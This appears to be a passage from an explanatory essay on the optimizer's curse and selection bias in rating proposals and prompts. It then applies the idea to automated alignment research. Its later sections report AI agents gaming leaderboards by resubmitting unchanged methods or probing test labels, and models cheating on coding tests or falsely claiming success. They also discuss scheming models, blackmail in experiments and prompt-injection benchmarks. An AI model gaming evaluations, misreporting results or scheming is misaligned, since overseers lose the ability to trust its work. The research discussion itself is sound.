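More ratings per proposal improve the choice itself, but they reduce the number of proposals that a laboratory can rate. Suppose it can collect 100 ratings, and the standard deviation of rating errors is three times that of true quality. One rating then has a reliability of 0.1, close to the estimate for the researchers' first scores in TASTE.

If the laboratory gives n independent ratings to each proposal, the variance of the average error is 9s²/n. Putting that into the normal-error formula gives the middle columns of the table. The last two columns assume instead that any two judges' errors on the same proposal correlate at 0.3.

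| Proposals | Ratings each | True lead, independent errors | Overstatement, independent errors | True lead, shared errors | Overstatement, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.79s | 7.1s | 0.79s | 7.1s |
| 50 | 2 | 0.96s | 4.3s | 0.86s | 5.0s |
| 25 | 4 | 1.09s | 2.5s | 0.86s | 3.7s |
| 20 | 5 | 1.12s | 2.0s | 0.84s | 3.3s |
| 10 | 10 | 1.12s | 1.0s | 0.74s | 2.5s |
| 5 | 20 | 0.97s | 0.4s | 0.58s | 1.7s |

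If rating errors are independent, a laboratory with 100 proposals would do better to discard 90 at random and rate the other ten carefully than to rate all 100 less carefully. The proposal it chose would beat the average proposal by about 40% more, and the overstatement of that proposal's value would fall by six sevenths.

This advantage mostly disappears when judges share errors. Rating each proposal two to four times is then only slightly better than rating it once, and rating it ten times is worse, because extra judges repeat the first judge's mistakes. The overstatement still falls with each step down the table, so a laboratory that mainly wants an accurate forecast should rate fewer proposals than one that mainly wants the best winner.

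Rating in two stages is better than any single-stage division, because the early ratings are too noisy to pick a winner but good enough to decide which proposals to rate again. Suppose the laboratory rates 50 proposals once, then has five more judges rate each of the ten highest. This also takes 100 ratings, but the winner's true lead is about 1.3s if errors are independent. If errors are correlated at 0.3, the lead is about 1.0s, still larger than for any other division in the table.

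The winner's average over all six ratings is still too high, by about 2.0s when errors are independent. The laboratory can shrink that average or ask someone new to rate the winner, but it shouldn't treat the second stage as a held-out evaluation, since those ratings helped pick the winner from the short list. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommended a similar strategy of trying hardest to disprove whatever looks best and then penalizing any uncertainty that remains.

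*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) examines the same trade-off for prompts, where an evaluation means testing one prompt on one question. When a task left little room for improvement, the best approach was to use nearly all the evaluations to test a few prompts thoroughly. When there was more room, it was better to keep trying more prompts. In the normal model, more room for improvement resembles a larger s, which makes each rating more reliable and a wide search more worthwhile.

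### Statistical inference on winners

Shrinkage treats true values as draws from a distribution. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and confidence intervals that need no prior because they treat the true values as fixed unknown numbers. The paper illustrates the methods with a policy maker who might choose job-training programs by their estimated effects on earnings.

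The basic method accounts for the fact that the winner's score had to exceed the runner-up's. An unbiased score with normal errors is equally likely to fall above or below the true value, but a winning score is more likely to fall above it, because scores lower than the runner-up's are excluded. The method estimates the true value by finding the one for which the observed score would be the median of the possible winning scores. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, a property called median-unbiasedness.

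Suppose the winner scores 8.5 and the judge's independent errors have a standard deviation of one point.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 7.5 | 8.2 |
| 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 8.4 | 1.7 |

The method barely changes the estimate for a clear winner, but it makes an absurdly large correction when the top two scores are nearly tied, as in the last row. A candidate with a much lower true value would usually win by a narrow margin if it won at all, so a narrow margin lowers the method's estimate of the winner's true value. Near-ties are common in large pools. In the running example, the top two of 100 scores are about half a point apart on average.

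Confidence intervals can become infinitely long for the same reason, so Andrews and colleagues also developed a hybrid method. It starts with intervals wide enough to cover all the candidates' true values at once, then uses them to limit the size of the correction. In their own simulations, Berman and colleagues found that the hybrid intervals were still wider than necessary. They proposed alternative intervals, which contained the true value as often as intended in every scenario they tried.

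*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid method assumes normally distributed errors whose sizes and correlations are known or can be estimated. This assumption is reasonable for a large trial, where each estimate is an average over many people, but harder to justify for three ratings of a research proposal.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add some randomness to the selection step. The winner's score then explains less of why it won, leaving more information for estimating its value. They report that their method picks winners nearly as good as the usual ones and gives shorter confidence intervals than existing approaches. They suggest using it for leaderboards of AI models, among other things.

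### A threshold for accepting anything

A laboratory can also decline to act until a candidate's score is high enough. Hu and Tang derive the best threshold for a single decision, for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. Let x be the measured improvement of a rewrite over the current instructions, and let μ be the average true improvement of such rewrites, which is often negative. With independent errors, the shrunk estimate of the true improvement is μ + r(x − μ), where r is the reliability. Accepting the rewrite makes sense only if this is above zero, which means:

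x > −μe²/s²

The same rule applies to funding research. Suppose proposals average 5 and a project is worth its cost only at a true value of 7, so μ is −2. If s and e are both one point, a proposal must score two points above the bar, or 9. If e rises to two points, it must score eight points above the bar, or 15. On a ten-point scale, no proposal could qualify on a single rating, so the laboratory would need more ratings per proposal.

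The usual alternative is a significance test, which requires an improvement too large for chance to easily explain. Its threshold depends only on the size of the errors, so it stays the same whether most past candidates succeeded or failed. Another option, called select-then-confirm, uses half the test questions to choose the best candidate and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half.

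Hu and Tang compared these rules with simple acceptance, which keeps the best rewrite whenever it scores higher than the current instructions. They first tested single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions per decision, simple acceptance lowered real accuracy by 0.47 percentage points on average, because most rewrites made the instructions worse. A threshold based on Bayes' rule, with μ and s estimated from a separate pilot run, did 0.77 points better per decision.

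The threshold helped mainly by reducing the number of changes the system accepted. With the threshold, the system accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% under simple acceptance. But 59% of the changes it accepted were still harmful, about the same share as under simple acceptance.

### What happened over whole runs

Real systems make many decisions in a row and usually reuse the same test questions. Hu and Tang therefore ran a larger study, and wrote down their hypotheses and methods before the first run. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with tasks including question sorting, banking queries and school mathematics. They tested each rule on each combination in eight runs of up to 20 rounds.

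With simple acceptance and 16 test questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the test questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A system with a small test set would therefore have reported large gains regardless of how much it had improved. On the banking queries, its reported score rose by 12.5 points while its real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

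None of the cautious rules beat simple acceptance overall. With 16 questions, the Bayesian threshold scored 2.1 points lower than simple acceptance, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 lower to 0.1 higher. On school mathematics, where the pilot data came from a single run, it scored 5.7 points lower, a statistically significant difference. Select-then-confirm scored 1.6 points lower on average, which could be due to chance. The significance test did far worse on question sorting, scoring 7.4 points lower with the smaller model and 12.3 lower with the larger one, because it rejected nearly everything, including real improvements.

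Hu and Tang suggest an explanation they call lock-in. Once a lucky rewrite becomes the current version, its score on the reused questions is too high. Any challenger has to beat that inflated score, which acts as an unintended threshold. Their data are consistent with this. With 16 questions, changes accepted after an earlier one were overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 under the model for fresh questions.

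Lock-in could also keep a system from finding real improvements, but replacing the questions each round did not help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. With 64 questions, the final gain was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with reused ones. This is weak evidence because there were only three runs of each.

Using a larger test set helped more than any acceptance rule. On question sorting, going from 16 to 256 questions raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. The larger test set made no clear difference in mathematics, where few rewrites helped much.

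The overstatement was not limited to weak models or poor starting instructions. Hu and Tang had a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, keep revising instructions that already worked well. With 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on question sorting and 11.7 on banking queries, while real accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

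They also tested GEPA, a published program that searches for better prompts. Given the same number of evaluations, it collected 91 candidate prompts with a 16-question test and only nine with a 256-question test. The real gains on question sorting were almost equal, at 18.5 points with the shorter test and 19.0 with the longer one. But the shorter test overstated the gain by 26.5 points, while the longer one slightly understated it.

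### How to report the gain

The acceptance rules did not fix the reported scores, so Hu and Tang also compared ways to correct them at the end of a run. The table shows how far several estimates were from the real gain, in percentage points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random variation.

| Estimate of the gain | Average bias, 16 test questions | Typical error, 16 test questions | Average bias, 256 test questions | Typical error, 256 test questions |
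|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own score | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Shrinkage from the system's own records | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| Fresh check on 16 questions | 0.0 | 10.7 | +0.1 | 12.3 |
| Fresh check on 64 questions | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Fresh check on 128 questions | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

The 64-question check scores only the starting and current instructions, so it takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a run with 16 test questions uses to compare candidates. It removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the average real gain of 6.2 points in those runs. A developer could use such a check to measure how much a type of system overstates its gains across many runs, but not to tell whether one run had worked.

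An unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. With 256 test questions, the system's own score was closer to the truth than a fresh check on 64 questions, because its bias was small compared with the check's random error.

Shrinkage had almost no bias on average because its errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. With simple acceptance and 16 questions, its estimates ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high, depending on the model and task. It corrected too much when the first rewrites had brought large real gains. Otherwise it corrected too little, because errors on the reused questions moved all the candidates' scores together.

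*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting method called SIREN for prompt and program searches of this kind. After the search ends, the developer freezes the short list of candidates, then repeatedly splits the questions in two, picks a winner on one part and scores it on the other. The average of those scores estimates how well the whole procedure of searching and then deploying a winner performs, and resampling the questions gives a confidence interval. The average does not estimate how well one particular winner performs, since different splits may select different candidates.

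In simulations and in tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the winner's own score sometimes overstated its performance, and reporting that score could change which system a developer would deploy. SIREN's estimates stayed close to the quantity they were meant to measure. Its mathematical guarantee requires a fixed short list and a selection rule that doesn't change abruptly with small changes in the scores. The method also needs many questions with known answers, so a laboratory couldn't apply it directly to a handful of expert ratings.

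A simpler correction subtracts the error expected for the best of N independent candidates, but candidates are rarely independent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* measured this dependence with two small language models on three text-classification tasks. Pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model were the most alike. A hundred of them would be equivalent to roughly two to four independent prompts, compared with 14 to 24 for a hundred handwritten ones.

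The study compared six ways of reporting the winner's score. Subtracting a correction based on the full number of prompts overcorrected so much that it was worse than no correction. When the correction used the effective number instead, no other method had a lower typical error. The paper describes similarity among prompts as increasing the bias, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. If the errors are equally large, a pool equivalent to three independent draws should have a much smaller bias than one equivalent to a hundred, which would also explain the overcorrection.

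### Where the prior comes from

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward", but several readers asked where the prior should come from. One objected that adjusted estimates are only another set of estimates, so choosing the highest brings the problem back. This is true of any mistakes in the prior, but the adjustment already accounts for random errors in the scores.

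The most detailed critique is Coverage Critic's essay *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Its author had led cost-effectiveness analysis at GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities. The essay accepts that the Bayesian method may work very well for organizations with plenty of data on their past estimates and the measured results. It argues that most charitable programs have no such data, because nobody has rigorously measured their effects and many causes are new.

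According to Coverage Critic, the usual substitutes don't solve this. Treating every possibility as equally likely can be badly wrong, since not knowing the odds is different from knowing they are even. An intuitive prior may be sensible, but putting it into a formula makes a guess look like a measurement. The essay recommends favoring options that look good under several different models, learning more about the subject, and funding work whose results will soon show whether the models were right.

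Defenders of the Bayesian method have two good replies. The first is that someone who declines to state a prior and takes a score at face value still assumes a reliability of 1. In the running example, where the reliability is 0.5, any assumed value between 0 and 1 would give a more accurate estimate of the winner's lead than the raw score does. A rough prior is therefore often enough to improve a forecast.

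The proposed alternatives also involve selection. If a laboratory picks the proposal that looks good under the most models, that count will be too high on average, because the proposal will look good under some models only because of their errors. Models that share assumptions will have the same errors, much like a panel of similar judges.

A rough prior is much riskier when it is used to decide whether to act. In the funding example, the threshold was two points above the bar when s was one point. If the laboratory wrongly thought s was half a point, it would set the threshold eight points above the bar and reject everything. This may partly explain why the Bayesian threshold did worst in mathematics, where Hu and Tang had the least pilot data.

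They also tested borrowed priors on single decisions. A prior from a pilot with a different model on the same task still avoided the losses of simple acceptance when there were few questions. A prior from a pilot on a different task also avoided them, but the resulting threshold was no better than an ordinary significance test. Data from another research field may therefore be a poor substitute for a laboratory's own results.

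Another reason a complete Bayesian correction is impossible is that it would have to cover every way the judge might be wrong, including ways nobody has thought of. Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* argued that even a superintelligent system would face this limit, because the world is always more complex than any model of it and a mind probably can't fully model itself. Partial corrections are still possible, but because they can miss errors, a corrected score can still be too high.

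Although outcome data for research proposals are lacking, a laboratory can still correct for random errors in its judges' ratings. It needs outcomes only to correct for errors that all the judges share.

A laboratory could estimate the average drop from rating to result by carrying out 16 proposals chosen at random. If the drop varies between projects with a standard deviation of two points, the estimate would have a standard error of half a point. At 100 hours each, the projects would take 1,600 hours. The laboratory could instead record how far each winning proposal's result fell below its score. The average shortfall would estimate the overstatement directly, without a prior, but only for the same generator, judge and pool size. If the laboratory replaced its models every few months, it would have to restart the record each time.

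## Choosing alignment research without an agreed measure of success

A laboratory that tests drugs or training methods can eventually compare its forecasts with its results. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, often doesn't allow that comparison. Researchers can observe how a model behaves in tests, but they most want to know how a more capable model will behave when its mistakes could do serious harm, which they can't safely test.

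AI companies hope to hand much of this research to AI agents. The worry about that plan has four premises:

1. Automated researchers will produce more alignment proposals and results than people can check thoroughly.
2. People, or models standing in for them, will choose among these largely by how convincing they look.
3. These judges will make large errors and will share some of them with one another and with the models that did the work.
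4. Evidence that a choice was wrong may arrive too late to prevent harm.

If all four premises are true, the chosen work will tend to look safer or more promising than it is, even if no person or model intends to deceive. The first three are enough to produce an optimizer's curse, and the fourth explains why people might not correct it in time.

Overrating a proposal usually wastes only a few months of work, because researchers who carry it out find that it doesn't help. Overrating a result about a model's safety is more serious, since it can lead a company to release a dangerous model.

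### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, give the fullest version of this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps human researchers estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the new model seems safe enough, the developers deploy it. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it.

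Much of alignment research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, since people get it right even if they can't state a rule. A task is hard to supervise when people's judgments are wrong in systematic ways. Deciding how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a larger one may be both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

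Developers train models partly on human approval, which teaches the models to avoid mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, and reviewers would catch 90 of them. If training removes 80 of those 90, the work is much better, but reviewers now find 10 mistakes and still miss the other 10. Someone who relied on the old ratio of nine caught mistakes to one missed would expect only about one hidden mistake. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued training could also make the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

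Agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow. The evidence from current models is about errors in general, not hidden ones. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

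Papers that are each correct can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming, but that all depend on the same theory of how models work. As an invented example, suppose the model has a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

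Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 9%, roughly ninety times as high. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

The optimizer's curse is only one of the causes of error in this argument.

| Cause of error | Would it remain if nobody chose among candidates? | What would reduce it |
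|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's curse: someone picks the most convincing of many results | No | More accurate judges, shrinkage, or a fresh evaluation |
| Training pressure: models learn to produce work that reviewers approve | Yes | A better training signal than approval |
| Faulty aggregation: someone combines related evidence as if it were independent | Yes, even if every paper is correct | An estimate of how the papers' uncertainties are related |

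These causes can add to one another. Training pressure, for example, raises the scores of the whole pool, which shrinkage can't correct. A laboratory could simplify the aggregation by having an agent pick a few key papers. But it would then have to trust the agent's selection, and if the agent picked the most convincing papers, the optimizer's curse would apply again.

### When a test can measure success

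If a test can measure success, people don't have to choose work by how convincing it looks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers for ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, applied them to a small open model and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The team also evaluated the results on one more benchmark, which they kept hidden from the agents.

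For all ten problems, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behavior for almost every problem in audits where another model invented new scenarios to provoke it. These results show that luck in scoring doesn't fully explain the gains.

The size of the gains is less certain. The agents' best methods outscored the best human ideas on all seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had made proposals. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scores, and Chen and colleagues point out that this selection biases it upward.

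For two problems, they also audited methods from different parts of the ranking. The audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

(Prompt injection means hiding instructions in the material that a model processes.) Choosing a middling method instead of a bad one helped a lot, but going on to choose the winner added little. Ordinary random error doesn't easily explain this, because under the normal model it shrinks differences above and below the middle by the same fraction. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may be unable to produce more improvement, or that such small models may already be about as safe as they can get. They audited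 only four methods per problem, so the gains may also continue too slowly to detect.

The choice of benchmarks mattered more than random error. When a team of agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score there. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on a third. Repeating the first benchmark wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the method did perform well on it. It would have been a mistake to treat that benchmark as a measure of resistance to prompt injection in general.

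Some agents exploited random error on purpose. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the cheating attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that resembles supervising AI systems more capable than people. A weak model supplies imperfect labels, and the researcher must train a stronger model on them. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine Claude agents scored 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work.

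The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they effectively used the test set to choose their methods. Some trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the version that happened to score best and built the next one from it. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted these tricks and recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

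Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding model worse. Wen and colleagues allowed some retuning for each dataset, so these figures may also be slightly high. When they adapted one of the top methods to the larger Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They think their adaptation may have been at fault.

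In both experiments, selection found useful methods, and held-out tests showed where those methods failed. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who worked on the second experiment, draws an optimistic conclusion from measurable problems like these. He suggests models could try many things, even if most are uninteresting, and researchers could then filter the findings and have models replicate the most interesting ones many times.

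Replication would remove much of the random error, but not an error that recurs every time, like the one in the single-benchmark result. A reader who commented on Leike's essay similarly objected that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same ones. The reader added that even writing code involves many small judgments, such as what to plot, so people can't isolate the doubtful parts and check only those.

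### Whether checking is easier than generating

People can often recognize good research that they couldn't have produced. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying their agents' methods took far less time than proposing them would have. But choosing from a large pool also requires accurate checking. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is sound, and a reviewer approves 90% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones. Then fewer than 1% of the approved proposals will be sound.

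*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) considers a better argument for relying on human checking. If people could solve alignment without AI, they must be able to recognize a solution, so they should also recognize one that an AI system produces. Carlsmith answers that people judging a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right. They may not have that assurance about a model that learned to win approval.

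How well people can check alignment research also depends on its type. Some aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a deception benchmark. Some resembles ordinary science, where experts can test an interpretation with new experiments or check a proof. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Conceptual research includes describing possible dangers, defining concepts such as agency, and writing the overall case that a system is safe.

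Even an experimental program includes conceptual judgments before anyone runs the experiments. In TASTE, safety researchers' first preferences between proposals agreed only 53% of the time. Judging a finished experiment should be easier, but researchers still have to decide what the results imply about a more capable model.

Carlsmith proposes using automated experiments to improve people's ability to check conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to catch them.

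Such exercises would directly measure some of the errors that the argument assumes, but they require questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if researchers can't evaluate performance on a task, they can't directly measure whether good performance carries over to it. They also doubt that existing methods of dividing a hard judgment into easier ones are enough. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, and nobody has a satisfactory way to recombine them.

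### When mistakes come to light

Scientists often correct their bad judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on such correction, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

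So far, however, many failures have appeared early enough for developers to address them. Leike recounts that several models from early 2025 cheated on tests, lied or were willing to blackmail people in experiments. Anthropic then added training data to reduce agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions such as blackmail that a model takes while working as an agent. This behavior fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. Cheating persisted, as the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 on impossible coding tasks shows. Anthropic's automated audits also found later models better aligned overall. These audits may overstate the improvement because the company used them to guide its changes, but Leike says other tests and users' impressions also showed progress.

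This record is good evidence about failures that people can recognize in current models, but weaker evidence about failures that appear only in more capable ones. Leike warns that current methods won't work in the same way once people can no longer understand what models are doing, and he says his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. The fourth premise therefore depends on whether the dangerous failures of future models will first appear in a milder form that researchers can study safely.

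### What a vague target adds

If "aligned" has no precise meaning, a result may have no single true value to compare with its score. One judge may think an aligned model follows instructions, and another that it protects the user's interests. If a model refuses a request that would harm the user, the first may give it a 3 and the second an 8 without either making an error. Their average of 5.5 doesn't estimate how well the model follows instructions or how well it protects the user's interests.

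Chen and colleagues faced this kind of question when their agents tried to reduce ten types of harmful behavior at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The version with the highest safety score, 48.0, refused harmless requests more often than the original model, which broke a rule the researchers had set in advance. The best version that passed scored only 21.6. On a refusal scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals and 10 is the worst, the rejected version scored 1.87 and the accepted one 1.05. Someone who thought a little extra refusal was acceptable in exchange for greater safety could reasonably have chosen the rejected version.

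Setting the rule in advance also kept the researchers from choosing a definition of success to suit the results. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally good results, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the top score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of the errors. If the laboratory can also choose among five definitions after seeing the scores, it has 500 scores to pick from, and the top score will be too high by about 3.0 standard deviations. A fresh evaluation won't correct this unless the laboratory settles on the definition first.

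Some comparisons are meaningful even when the target is vague. Under almost any definition of alignment, a model that lies about finishing its work is worse than an otherwise identical one that admits failure. Vagueness matters most when the candidates involve different trade-offs, as the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model did.

### Proofs and the choice of what to prove

A laboratory can make the target precise by writing a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what a system must do. Agents can then search for a proof that the system meets the specification, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify the proof. This nearly eliminates errors in judging whether the agents have proved the statement. The laboratory could generate 10,000 attempts without an optimizer's curse, because a convincing but invalid proof would fail the check.

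People would still have to judge whether the proved statement is the right one. A proof that a program never opens a network connection doesn't show that the program will never persuade someone to open one for it. The proof also depends on a mathematical description of the computer and its surroundings, which may leave out something important.

If agents propose the specifications too, people will have to choose among them, and the optimizer's curse can arise again. Requiring a proof could make this choice worse. When one specification implies another, any proof of the stronger one also proves the weaker one. A laboratory that generated many specifications and kept those its agents could prove would therefore tend to keep weak ones.

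A theorem about choosing among options illustrates both the value and the limits of proof. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted pool instead of taking the highest-scoring option. If the average error in the pool is at most c, the expected overstatement is at most c/f. In the worst case, all of the error is in the top fraction.

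If c is 0.1 points, choosing from the top 10% limits the expected overstatement to one point, and choosing from the top 1% limits it to ten. These limits hold for any distribution of errors, including one with rare, very large errors. But the method requires a trusted pool and a value for c. Nobody can estimate c without some way of learning true values, and c has no meaning if the true values are undefined.

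### The case for and against foundational theory

Some researchers therefore want a better theory of agents and goals before anyone writes specifications for advanced AI. Demski and Garrabrant argue that existing theory mostly describes agents that stand outside the world they act on and can model it completely. A real AI system is a small part of its world, and it may have to reason about itself or build a more capable successor. They say we don't yet know what it would mean for such a successor not to be malicious. None of the variants of Goodhart's law would arise if a system directly optimized what people want instead of a proxy for it.

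Demski and Garrabrant also show how formal work can expose a flaw in a design that looks reasonable. A program has to take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it proves that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If the program proved the statement "taking the $5 brings $5, and taking the $10 brings $0", it would take the $5. The claim about the $10 would then be true in the logical sense, because the program would never take the $10.

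A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. With enough time to search, the program finds that proof and takes the $5. An informal reviewer could easily have approved this design, but the theorem shows that it fails without anyone building the program. Theory can provide some of the safe, early feedback that alignment research otherwise lacks. It could also let people focus on a few definitions instead of skimming thousands of results.

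The main objection is that choosing a definition is itself conceptual research. Carlsmith counts efforts to formalize agency in this category, because experiments and proofs can't establish that a definition captures what matters. People have a poor record of settling such questions, and a mistake in a definition would affect every result based on it. Looking for counterexamples can rule out a definition but can't show that it is right.

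Existing theories are also far from practical use. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is impossible to compute. Demski and Garrabrant say that existing results on when an agent can trust its future self apply only to limited kinds of decision-making. It is unclear how soon such work could yield a specification for the large neural networks companies now train.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build, without a major conceptual advance, an AI system that does alignment research as well as top human experts. He expects safe superintelligence to require conceptual work, but hopes such systems could do much of it. If they did, people would still have to judge the definitions and theories the systems proposed.
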